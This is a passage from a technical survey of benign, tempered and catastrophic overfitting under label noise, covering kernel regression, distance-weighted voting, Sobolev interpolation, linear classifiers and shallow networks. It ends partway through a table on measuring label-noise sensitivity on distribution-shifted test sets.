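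The sampler account also needs a change for networks that do not interpolate. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a Wide ResNet on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and compared its mistakes on training and test images throughout training. The two patterns stayed close as the network fitted more of the noise. Similarly, in kernel classifiers, stronger regularisation, which discourages a close fit to the labels, reduced the fitted noise on training and test digits together. In both cases, the test predictions resembled the labels the model had fitted rather than the full set of noisy labels. Nakkiran and Bansal have no precise conjecture for this case because they do not know which groups of inputs it should cover.

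Even for interpolating classifiers, feature calibration is not a complete theory. Nakkiran and Bansal state it for "natural" distributions without defining "natural" or specifying which learning methods it covers. It cannot hold for every interpolating method, since ensembles and Nikolaou's lookup learner violate it. For shallow networks, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite theoretical analyses of training in which fitting noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse. These analyses imply that error rises with noise, but not that it rises one-for-one. No proof yet shows that gradient descent on a standard deep network leads to e = p. Such a proof would have to explain why the prediction for a new input follows a single noisy label rather than the majority label among many similar training examples.

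## Kernel methods and distance-weighted voting

Kernel regression and distance-weighted voting both predict from a weighted sum of training labels, and a formula sets the weights. The weights can be used to calculate how many noisy labels each prediction effectively depends on. Changing one parameter in the formula can change the overfitting from benign to tempered or catastrophic.

### Kernel regression and its eigenvalues

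A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The Laplace kernel is exp(−distance/w) and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−distance²/w²), where the bandwidth w sets how quickly similarity fades. To classify mangoes, kernel regression codes "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and computes

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ).

The sign of f(x) gives the class. The coefficients c solve the linear equations (K + δI)c = y, where K is the n-by-n table of similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. With δ = 0, f reproduces every label exactly. A positive δ, known as a ridge, prevents this exact fit.

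Every kernel of this kind is a sum of patterns:

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The patterns φᵢ, called eigenfunctions, are uncorrelated over the input distribution, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are their weights, in decreasing order. For the Laplace and Gaussian kernels, the first patterns are broad and smooth, and later ones vary over shorter distances. The smaller a pattern's eigenvalue, the more examples the method needs to learn it. To fit one wrong label among many right ones, the method has to use the fine patterns, so the harm from wrong labels depends on how fast the eigenvalues shrink.

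### The kernel theorem

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues derived the limiting squared error of kernel regression when each training target is the true value plus random noise of variance s². The lowest possible squared error on equally noisy test targets is s². Squared error has no chance level, so "catastrophic" here means the error grows without limit.

| Ridge | Eigenvalues | Limiting squared error | Class |
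|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Any with a finite sum | s² | Benign |
| Zero | 1/(i · (log i)^a), a > 1 | s² | Benign |
| Zero | i^(−a), a > 1 | a · s² | Tempered |
| Zero | i^(−log i), or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The excess squared error in the tempered case is therefore (a − 1)². The very slow decay in the second row is the condition Bartlett and colleagues found for benign overfitting in linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues know of no common kernel that satisfies it when the input dimension is fixed.

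A fixed ridge gives benign behaviour but prevents interpolation. Mallinar and colleagues describe how to get both by adding a constant δ to the kernel only when its two inputs are identical. The method then reproduces every training label, and its predictions on new inputs are exactly those of kernel regression with ridge δ. The resulting map of the mangoes is much like the dotted map, with a spike at each miscopied mango and a smooth function everywhere else.

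### Steps of the power-law proof

The proof starts from an existing formula for the expected squared error. With no ridge, the formula is

squared error ≈ F · (Σ (1 − uᵢ)²vᵢ² + s²), where F = n / (n − Σ uᵢ²).

Here vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the true function, and uᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the share of pattern i that the method learns. The number κ takes whatever value makes the shares uᵢ add up to n. The proof then has four steps:

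1. As n grows, κ goes to zero, so every uᵢ approaches 1. The method learns the true function, and only F · s² remains.
2. For λᵢ = i^(−a), the shares are uᵢ = 1/(1 + κi^a). Replacing their sum by an integral gives n ≈ κ^(−1/a) · ∫ dx/(1 + x^a), with x running from zero to infinity.
3. In the same way, Σ uᵢ² ≈ κ^(−1/a) · ∫ dx/(1 + x^a)². The second integral is exactly (a − 1)/a times the first, so Σ uᵢ² ≈ n(a − 1)/a.
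4. Substituting this into F gives n / (n − n(a − 1)/a) = a.

For a = 2, the two integrals are π/2 and π/4, so F = 2.

Because the shares add up to n, 1/F equals Σ uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)/n, and only partly learned patterns contribute to this sum. With fast decay, the shares drop abruptly from 1 to 0, so few patterns are partly learned and F is large. With very slow decay, the method learns a little of very many patterns, so the noise is spread across them and F is close to 1.

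*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a test for catastrophic overfitting that also works when the eigenvalues do not follow an exact power law. Let T be the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest eigenvalue in that sum. Overfitting is catastrophic if and only if k/T grows without limit as k increases. For λᵢ = i^(−a), k/T approaches a − 1, the same factor as in the excess error.

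### The step that is not rigorous

Replacing sums with integrals is safe because the proof bounds the sum in step 2 between two integrals that differ by 1. The starting formula is the weak point because its derivations use approximations from statistical physics, mainly replacing the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian random numbers. Actual eigenfunctions are uncorrelated but not independent. For example, cos x and cos 2x are uncorrelated when x is spread evenly around a circle, yet cos x determines cos 2x exactly.

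*Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered when the eigenvalues decay as a power law and catastrophic when they decay exponentially. The proof does not require Gaussian variables, but it still assumes independence. The paper also reports a possible counterexample among real kernels. On a two-dimensional disk, the error of the Laplace kernel stayed bounded as n grew, while the error of a kernel that describes very wide networks with one hidden layer kept rising, although both have power-law eigenvalues. This suggests that the eigenvalues alone may not determine the type of overfitting.

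Other work partly supports the theorem. For exponents just above 1, *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) proves under weaker assumptions that overfitting is "nearly tempered", meaning that the error due to noise may grow with n, but only slowly. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing the features with Gaussian ones leaves the performance of kernel ridge regression unchanged. The theorem is best treated as a good approximation that needs checking for each kernel.

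### The Laplace and Gaussian kernels

When the inputs fill D dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel shrink like i^(−(D + 1)/D), so a = 1 + 1/D and the predicted excess is s²/D. For the mangoes, D = 2, so the predicted excess is half the noise variance. The kernel is tempered in every fixed dimension but gets closer to benign as D grows.

The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel shrink roughly like exp(−i^(2/D)), faster than any power of i, so the theorem predicts catastrophic overfitting. The two formulas differ only in whether the distance is squared. The Gaussian kernel is extremely smooth, so a function built from it must swing widely elsewhere if it bends sharply to reach a wrong label. *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) proved that in fixed dimension the interpolating solution never reaches the best possible error,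 even if the bandwidth changes with n. With enough noise, it is always worse than predicting zero everywhere.

Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 independent Gaussian features with exact power-law eigenvalues and s² = 1. At n = 1,024, the squared error was close to *a* across a range of exponents. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the Gaussian assumption, because the data were generated to satisfy it.

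Their experiments with real kernels test that assumption better. The inputs were random points on a sphere, and the targets were pure noise around zero. Over 100 runs, the Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.1 was benign, the Laplace kernel without a ridge was tempered, and the Gaussian kernel without a ridge was catastrophic. The excess error of the Laplace kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/D, but it is unclear from the results whether it approached s²/D or a smaller multiple of 1/D.

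The Gaussian kernel's error grows once the number of training examples n passes a critical value, which can be very large. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, a million training examples were not enough to reach it. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the kernel's tempered-looking curve there is weak evidence against the theorem.

### From squared error to classification error

A sweep measures how many predictions have the wrong sign, which squared error does not determine. If the true value is +1, a prediction of 0.1 has a large squared error but the right sign. Dividing every prediction by ten changes the squared error but not the classifications.

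Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived an exact classification error for a family of kernels on a two-class task with a linear true rule, where a fixed share of training labels is random and n grows in proportion to D. The clean error is

e = arccos(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the true rule's scores on new inputs. A correlation of 0.9 gives an error of about 14%, whatever the scale of the predictions. For some kernels in this family, the error is lowest before the method interpolates. For others, it keeps falling until interpolation. At the boundary between these two groups, the interpolating solution has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

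For fixed D, a rough calculation shows what the kernel theorem might imply for a sweep. **This is a heuristic, not a theorem.** Flipping a label of +1 with probability p gives a label with mean 1 − 2p and variance 4p(1 − p). Suppose that predictions for good mangoes vary around 1 − 2p with a Gaussian distribution, and that their variance is the theorem's excess, (a − 1) · 4p(1 − p). A prediction has the wrong sign when it falls below zero, so

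e(p) ≈ Φ( −(1 − 2p) / √(4p(1 − p)(a − 1)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. At p = 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the label variance is 0.64. For a = 2, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the error is Φ(−0.75), or about 0.23. For a = 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the error is Φ(−1.5), or about 0.07.

| p | a = 2 (Laplace, D = 1) | a = 1.25 (Laplace, D = 4) |
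|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both curves bend, although the squared error is exactly proportional to the noise variance. With a = 1.25, the overfitting would look almost benign in a sweep that stopped at p = 0.1.

The Laplace kernel in one dimension gives an exact check on the heuristic. For large n, its prediction interpolates linearly between the labels of neighbouring training inputs. The sign therefore matches the label of the nearer input, so the classifier is one-nearest-neighbour and its error away from class borders is exactly p. The heuristic is fairly close at p = 0.2, where it gives 0.23, but at p = 0.01 it gives an error below one in a million when the true error is 1%. A single mislabelled neighbour is enough to change the sign, and a Gaussian distribution badly underestimates how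 often that happens. The values for a = 1.25 at small p may be too low for the same reason.

The theorem's Gaussian assumption also leads it to overestimate the excess squared error by half in this case, though the kernel is still tempered. At a new input a fraction t of the way between two training inputs, the prediction weights their labels by 1 − t and t. The average of (1 − t)² + t² is 2/3, so the excess squared error is two thirds of the noise variance, while the theorem predicts the full variance.

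### Voting by distance

The Nadaraya–Watson interpolator has no equations to solve. It classifies a new mango x by the sign of

Σ yᵢ / (distance from x to xᵢ)^β,

so every mango in the notebook votes, and its vote shrinks as a power β of its distance. At a training mango, the distance is zero and the vote is infinite, so the rule returns the recorded label there. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, also published as *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, showed how the class depends on β. The rule is benign if β = D, a result that dates from 1998, tempered if β is larger and catastrophic if β is smaller.

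This is because, if inputs are spread evenly over D dimensions, the i-th nearest neighbour lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/D), so its vote is proportional to i^(−β/D). The table shows the resulting idealised vote shares.

| β/D | Nearest neighbour's share, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 1,000,000 | Share of the farthest half, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 0.06% | below 0.001% |
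| 1 | 13% | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 30% | 29% |

When β is larger than D, a fixed number of nearest neighbours, say k, keeps almost all of the voting power however large n becomes. The prediction is wrong if all k have wrong labels, which has probability p^k. It can be wrong only if at least one does, which has probability at most kp. The full proof replaces these estimates by

C₁ · p^c ≤ e ≤ C₂ · p · (log(1/p))^(1/(1 − D/β)),

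where C₁, C₂ and c depend only on β/D. For β = 2D, c = 4, so the limiting error lies between multiples of p⁴ and p · (log(1/p))². For β = 1.5D, c is 32. It grows without limit as β approaches D, which fits with the error vanishing at β = D.

When β equals D, the votes from the nearest neighbour outward are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like log n. Any fixed number of neighbours gradually loses influence, which averages out the noise. Distant training points lose influence too, so the vote remains local. Both changes are slow because the total vote only about doubles between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. A sweep at realistic n could therefore make this benign rule look tempered.

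When the distance exponent β is smaller than the input dimension D, distant training points keep a fixed share of the vote and can outvote a small region of the other class. Barzilai and colleagues proved this with a small ball of inputs labelled −1 inside a shell of many more inputs labelled +1. The shell's combined vote is large enough to misclassify the whole ball, so for any flip probability p up to 0.49, the error is at least a positive constant that does not depend on p.

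They also define "catastrophic" this way, meaning that for some distribution the error stays above a constant that does not depend on p. They prefer this definition because the original can count a predictor as tempered even if it is constant outside the training set. In their one-dimensional experiment, n was 2,000 and 10% of the inputs had the correct label −1. As β fell below 1, the error quickly reached 0.1 at every p they tested, because the rule misclassified the whole minority region. The original definition would count that error as tempered.

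This kind of failure would look like a high, flat curve on a sweep. The proof's argument also works at p = 0, so the distant votes would do the same harm if every label were correct, and the intercept would already include the excess error.

Barzilai and colleagues repeated the experiment on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best power was 2, the dimension of the surface. So the relevant D is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy, which is rarely known for real data. They suggest erring towards a larger β, since an overestimate leads to tempered overfitting, while an underestimate risks catastrophic overfitting.

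### Smooth interpolation in Sobolev spaces

The kernel results concern particular formulas, whereas Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, ask whether any sufficiently smooth function can fit noisy labels benignly. They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order m. The size of each is the q-th root of the integral of its absolute value to the power q. They consider functions that fit every training label and have a norm at most γ times the smallest norm of any interpolating function.

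Their theorem states that, for large enough n, all such functions have an excess loss of at least

C · γ^(−qD/(mq − D))

with high probability, where C does not depend on n. More data therefore cannot bring the error down to the Bayes error. The proof has three steps:

1. Placing a separate smooth bump at each training input gives one function that fits all the labels, which limits how large the smallest norm can be.
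2. A fixed share of the training inputs have noisy labels and lie at least about n^(−1/D) from every other training input.
3. A function with a limited norm can't return to the correct value immediately next to most of these inputs. Each has a bad neighbourhood with a volume of about 1/n, and the number of neighbourhoods is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink.

The misclassified regions around mangoes with miscopied labels in the nearest-neighbour map behave the same way. The theorem does not apply to the dotted map because its spikes are too sharp to satisfy the norm limit.

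The theorem requires m to lie between D/q and 1.5D/q. The Laplace kernel corresponds to the Sobolev space with q = 2 and m = (D + 1)/2, so the theorem covers it in odd dimensions from D = 3 upwards. At D = 3, the bound is proportional to γ^(−6), so allowing twice the minimum norm weakens it by a factor of 64. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves a related result for kernels with Sobolev function spaces, including when the bandwidth varies.

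Karhadkar and colleagues assume a fixed D and an input density that is bounded above and below. Their result is only a lower bound, so it rules out benign overfitting but does not distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. It applies to losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label, such as squared error. A function could stay a fixed distance from the correct value around many noisy inputs and still have the correct sign on most of the surrounding volume, so the theorem gives no lower bound on classification error.

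## Linear classifiers and neural networks: the effect of input dimension and model size

In the kernel results, D stayed fixed as n grew, so each mislabelled training point could still cause errors on new inputs near it. This need not happen when D is much larger than n. Even a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, can then fit every wrong label and still classify almost all new inputs correctly.

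### Fitting a wrong label in a direction of its own

A linear classifier multiplies each measurement of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of this score, w · x, gives the class. Suppose that a laboratory takes D = 100,000 measurements of each mango instead of only colour and softness, and that each mango has the form

x = yμ + z.

Here y is +1 for a good mango and −1 for a bad one, and z is noise, drawn independently for each measurement from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The mangoes form two clusters centred at μ and −μ. In this example ‖μ‖ = 10, and the notebook again lists n = 1,000 mangoes, 100 of them with miscopied labels.

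The weights w = μ/‖μ‖² give a new mango a score of y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sign is practically always right. To make the classifier also fit miscopied mango i, subtract (2yᵢ/D)zᵢ from w. This has two effects:

- The product zᵢ · zᵢ is close to D, so the score of mango i moves by about 2, from yᵢ to −yᵢ, and now matches the wrong label.
- For any other mango with noise z, the product zᵢ · z is typically about √D, or 316. That mango's score moves by only about 2/√D = 0.006, up or down at random.

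All 100 corrections together move a new mango's score by about 2√(pn/D) = 0.06, far too little to change its sign. The classifier therefore interpolates with almost no clean error. With only two measurements per mango, the correction for one mango would shift many other scores as much as its own.

Bartlett and colleagues found the same mechanism in linear regression, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to solutions that are smallest under other norms.

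### Maximum-margin classifiers

Building the classifier by hand requires knowing which labels are wrong, but gradient descent is not given this information. When some linear classifier fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest w for which every training score has the same sign as its recorded label and an absolute value of at least 1.

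Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, work out its geometry for noise vectors that are exactly at right angles to each other and to μ. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, their geometry implies a clean error of about

e = Φ(−d), with d² = (D/n) · (1 − 2p)²g² / (1 − (1 − 2p)²g) and g = n‖μ‖² / (D + n‖μ‖²).

The table applies this formula to n = 1,000 and D = 10,000. The values are approximate because real noise vectors are only roughly at right angles to each other.

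| ‖μ‖ | Clean error, p = 0 | Clean error, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 43% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 0.9% |

Moving the clusters apart soon removes nearly all errors when no labels are flipped, but with flips the error levels off at 0.9%. As the clusters separate, a mislabeled training point lies deeper inside the wrong cluster for its label, so the classifier has to rely more on noise directions to fit it.

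For very distant clusters, the formula becomes

e = Φ( −(1 − 2p) / √(4p(1 − p) · n/D) ),

which is the kernel heuristic with n/D in place of a − 1. It gives the following idealised sweeps.

| p | D = 10n | D = 100n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### The phase transition and its conditions

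Hashimoto and colleagues also prove bounds that do not need exact right angles. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the noise vectors have similar lengths, their bound has the form

noisy-label error ≤ p + C/(1 − 2p)² · ( pn/D + 1/‖μ‖² + D/(n‖μ‖⁴) ).

The phase transition is at ‖μ‖² ≈ D/n. Below it, the last term dominates, and the bound falls quickly as the clusters move apart. Above it, the first term, which does not depend on ‖μ‖, dominates for any fixed p. Without label noise the first term is absent, so the bound keeps falling. Lower bounds for a narrower class of distributions show the same transition, so it is not just an artifact of the proof.

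The theorem requires the noise vectors to be nearly at right angles to each other, which takes a large D. For Gaussian noise, D must be large compared with n², and overfitting is then benign exactly when ‖μ‖ is large compared with (D/n)^(1/4). For noise with heavier tails but a bounded fourth moment, D of order n³ is enough. Earlier theorems for noisy labels covered only thin-tailed noise and weak signals, but Hashimoto and colleagues show that neither restriction is necessary and that the noise vectors can have very different lengths.

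At n = 1,000, these conditions require at least a million measurements. The idealised tables suggest that the error can be small with far fewer, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

Features in real data rarely all have the same variance. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) covers data with some high-variance directions, provided that their number is a small fraction of n and the remaining variance is spread over many low-variance directions. The clean error can then be arbitrarily close to zero at a small constant p.

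"Benign" has a slightly different meaning in these theorems than in the work of Mallinar and colleagues, who fix the task and let n grow. According to *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026), benign overfitting is a property of a sequence of learning problems whose dimension, signal and noise may all change with n. A theorem that requires D to exceed n² therefore doesn't describe the effect of collecting more examples of the same kind, because that leaves D unchanged.

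### What a bias term changes

The classifiers so far have no bias term (or intercept), a constant b that most linear classifiers in practice add to every score. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, treats b as the weight of one extra measurement that equals 1 for every input. This shared measurement makes the noise vectors slightly less perpendicular, so the proof requires more total variance in the other measurements.

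Under the mildest assumptions, the total noise variance must be at least of order n², or n²/p when labels are flipped. If the variance is equal in all directions, the theorem without a bias term already requires n³, so adding a bias term doesn't change the requirement. The bias term can matter when the variance is unequal.

The factor 1/p is largest when very few labels are wrong, which conflicts with Kondo's interpretation of it as a penalty for high noise. The requirement grows without limit as p approaches zero, yet the factor is absent at p = 0. This suggests that the factor comes from the method of proof, which Kondo acknowledges is possible for the extra terms in general.

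### When dimension grows only in proportion to n

Wen and colleagues study the same two clusters with D/n fixed above 1. A linear classifier has one weight per measurement, so this also fixes the number of parameters per example. As n grows, the error of the maximum-margin classifier goes to zero if all the labels are correct, but stays above a positive constant if some are flipped.

The reason is short enough to give here. Consider the roughly pn/2 good mangoes recorded as bad:

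1. An interpolating classifier gives each of them a negative score, so their average also has a negative score.
2. That average is μ plus the average of pn/2 noise vectors, which has a length of about √(2D/(pn)).
3. If w has length 1, the score of μ itself can therefore be at most about √(2D/(pn)), however far apart the clusters are.
4. The clean error is then at least about Φ(−√(2D/(pn))).

If D/n stays fixed, this bound does not shrink as n grows, but it can be very small. At D = 2n, it is about 0.08% for p = 0.4 and about 0.0004% for p = 0.2. The theorem therefore proves that some excess error persists, but not that it is large enough to notice. Wen and colleagues also prove that stopping training early brings the error to zero as n grows.

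They started from a difference between two image networks. ResNet-18 did not get worse late in training on the original CIFAR-10 labels, but the validation loss of ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose when they trained it for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. They suspected that the rise came from wrong labels in ImageNet, where the network has only about ten parameters per image. A rising loss is weak evidence of more misclassifications, because the loss also penalises confidence in wrong answers.

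In their noisy CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy fell late in training, which supports the idea that wrong labels cause the deterioration. The fall occurred at all six noise levels (p = 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1) and was sharper with more noise. These runs do not test the theorem's condition on D/n, because D/n was the same in all of them.

A second experiment fixed p at 0.2 and varied the width of a 16-layer Wide ResNet from one to four times the basic width. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy rose with width, most steeply among the narrowest networks. Wen and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory, in which a higher ratio of parameters to examples reduces the harm from label noise. However, widening a network adds parameters without adding input dimensions, while their theorem concerns a model with equal numbers of each. They acknowledge that it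 is unclear how parameters in the linear model correspond to those in a network.

### Networks with very high-dimensional inputs

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, separate the two numbers. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of any width, trained by gradient descent on two clusters with noisy labels. Only the first layer of weights changes during training. The main assumptions, up to constants, are:

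- D is at least n² log n and at least n‖μ‖².
- ‖μ‖² is at least log n.
- p is below a small constant, though the flips may depend on the input.
- The initial weights and the training steps are small.

With high probability, the network then fits every training label and has a noisy-label error of at most

p + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(CD)).

For independent flips, dividing the second term by 1 − 2p gives a bound on the clean error. The proof shows that the losses of all training examples fall at roughly the same rate, so the mislabelled ones never dominate the weight updates. This relies on the inputs being nearly perpendicular.

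The theorem requires D to exceed n‖μ‖², so it applies only on the weak-signal side of the phase transition. The task is also simple, because a linear classifier would be optimal. The result therefore shows that overfitting can still be benign when a nonlinear network is trained, but it does not show this for tasks that need a nonlinear network.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, reduce the requirement on D from n² log n to a constant multiple of n. They use a similar network and clusters, but a different loss, and they flip a fixed number of labels, pn. If the signal is strong enough and p is below a small constant, the clean error lies between

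exp(−C₁D/(pn)) and exp(−C₂D/(pn)),

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the network's width. If the signal is too weak, the error is at least 1/8.

This result's bound agrees with that of Wen and colleagues, although here overfitting counts as benign even when D is only proportional to n. With D/n fixed, the error is a positive constant, and it goes to zero only if D/n grows. A large fixed ratio makes the error exponentially small, and whether that counts as benign depends on the definition.

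### From tempered to benign in one family of networks

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer at both extremes of D, using the synthetic task in which the correct label is always the same. Mallinar and colleagues had found tempered overfitting on this task with D = 10. Kornowski and colleagues rely on a known result that gradient descent with very small steps, once it fits every label, converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though such a point need not have the largest margin.

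For D = 1, they prove that the expected clean error of any such network lies between a multiple of p⁵ and a multiple of √p. The lower bound comes from runs of five consecutive wrong labels, which force the network to be wrong somewhere between them. If training reaches a local optimum of the margin problem, the error lies between two multiples of p. Around an isolated wrong label, the network's output then runs in a straight line from −1 at the mislabelled input to +1 at the next correct one, so it changes sign halfway, where one-nearest-neighbour would. The result holds for any width that can fit the data.

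For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, overfitting n training examples is benign if the input dimension D is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, the flip probability p is below a constant, and the margin is close to the largest possible. This is because large bias terms in the hidden units can make the output positive everywhere, so the network has to fit only the pn wrong labels separately, rather than each of the (1 − p)n correct ones. When p is small, this takes much smaller weights overall, and maximising the margin favours small weights.

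On the same task, networks without bias terms can overfit catastrophically. If such a network has two hidden units and fits even one wrong label, it misclassifies at least half of all inputs. The bias term matters much more here than in Kondo's setting, where a border through the origin separates the two clusters.

Kornowski and colleagues ran flip probability sweeps at the input dimensions in between. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on n = 500 or 2,000 examples, with flip probability p from 0.05 to 0.5 and ten seeds per point. Every network interpolated. When the input dimension D was small relative to n, the error stayed close to p. As D increased, the error fell towards zero, first at low p. Near p = 0.5, it remained well above zero even at the highest D, as in the idealised sweeps for linear classifiers.

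At n = 500 and three values of D, networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units gave almost identical curves, although the wider network had 60 times as many parameters. A network with two hidden layers gave curves much like those for a network with one.

### Parameters, dimension and their ratios to n

These results involve the number of parameters, the input dimension D, and the ratio of either one to n. In a linear classifier without a bias term, the number of parameters equals D, so no experiment on it can separate their effects. The table shows what each result assumes.

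| Result | Input dimension | Number of parameters | Effect of flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues, linear | At least about n² | Equal to D | Benign if the signal is strong enough |
| Wen and colleagues, linear | Fixed multiple of n | Equal to D | Lasting excess error |
| Frei and colleagues, network | At least about n² log n | Any width | Benign if the signal is strong enough |
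| Karhadkar, George and colleagues, network | At least a multiple of n | Any width | Error shrinks exponentially in D/(pn) |
| Kornowski and colleagues, network | 1 | Enough to interpolate | Tempered |
| Kornowski and colleagues, network | At least about n² | Enough to interpolate | Benign for small p |
| Wen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,072, about 0.06n | Varied through width | Less harm in wider networks |

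In all the theorems, the outcome depends on D relative to n, and extra width is neither necessary nor harmful. Width did matter in the CIFAR-10 experiment. This may be because a wider network computes more features from the same image, so the relevant dimension is that of the learned features rather than the pixels. Another possible explanation is that the narrowest networks could barely fit the noisy labels, whereas even the smallest of Kornowski and colleagues' networks had about 25 parameters per example. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Madhow and Wang's bound for randomly drawn networks gets worse with width, but it is only an upper bound.

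The slope-one theorem in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* requires n to be large compared with D² log D, while most results proving benign overfitting in networks require D to be at least about n². Standard image datasets fall in the wide gap between these conditions.

### Reading a sweep made on a small subsample

Training on fewer images to save computing time changes both ratios, as the table shows for CIFAR-10 and a network with ten million parameters.

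| Training images | D/n | Parameters per image |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 6 | 20,000 |

A sweep on 500 images could therefore look much flatter than one on the full dataset, even with the same network and values of p. The excess error of Nikolaou's network grew with n, which fits this pattern. The smaller sample also raises the error at p = 0, which flattens the curve further by leaving less room for the error to increase.

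The pixel count probably overstates the effect. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions. Enlarging the images would raise D without adding independent directions. Even with D = 3,072, the condition D ≥ n² log n would hold for CIFAR-10 only up to about 30 training images, so a flat curve on a subsample of ordinary size is not evidence for that theorem either.

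For an interpolating network, a steep curve on a small subsample is more informative than a flat one, because adding data lowers D/n and so tends to remove any robustness due to high dimension. A flat curve needs to be checked at larger n. Repeating p = 0 and one intermediate value, such as p = 0.2, at two or three larger training set sizes is enough to show whether e(p) − e(0) grows. Changing the network's width at a fixed n shows separately whether the number of parameters matters.

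## Testing the same models on shifted inputs

In every sweep so far, the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. In practice, the two may differ. For example, a classifier trained on mangoes from one market may have to judge mangoes from another, where the fruit is riper or comes from different trees. Flipped training labels could increase error more on these shifted inputs than on the original test set, or less. An experimenter can measure the difference without retraining, by scoring the classifiers from an ordinary sweep on a second test set of shifted inputs.

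### One set of models, several test sets

The experimenter corrupts the training labels and trains at each flip probability p exactly as before, then measures each classifier's error on an in-distribution test set and on one or more shifted test sets, all with clean labels. The experimenter doesn't use the shifted inputs for training or for deciding when to stop. Since the same classifiers produce all the error curves, a difference between the curves can't come from differences in label flips, seeds or training length.

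Many experimenters take their shifted images from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, and introduces a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. These images are only for testing, not for training. Each is an altered copy of a test image and keeps its label, so the change is a covariate shift as long as the object stays recognisable. If heavy blur makes cats look exactly like dogs, the Bayes error on the shifted set is above zero, and even the best classifier does worse there.

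The same paper defines "flip probability" as the chance that a small perturbation of the image, such as a slight tilt, changes a network's prediction. This is unrelated to the probability of flipping a training label.

### Separating the shift penalty from sensitivity to noise

Let e(p) be the error on the in-distribution test set and e′(p) the error on a shifted one. The obvious comparison is the gap e′(p) − e(p), but part of this gap usually exists before anyone flips a label. That part, e′(0) − e(0), is the shift penalty. Subtracting it leaves the extra sensitivity to noise:

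extra sensitivity = [e′(p) − e′(0)] − [e(p) − e(0)].

The extra effect of label noise on shifted inputs is the rise in shifted error as the flip probability goes from 0 to p, minus the rise in in-distribution error over the same range. The table shows invented error rates for a mango classifier at its home market and two other markets.

| Test set | Error at p = 0 | Error at p = 0.2 | Gap to home at p = 0.2 | Extra sensitivity |
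|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home market | 0.05 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Market A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
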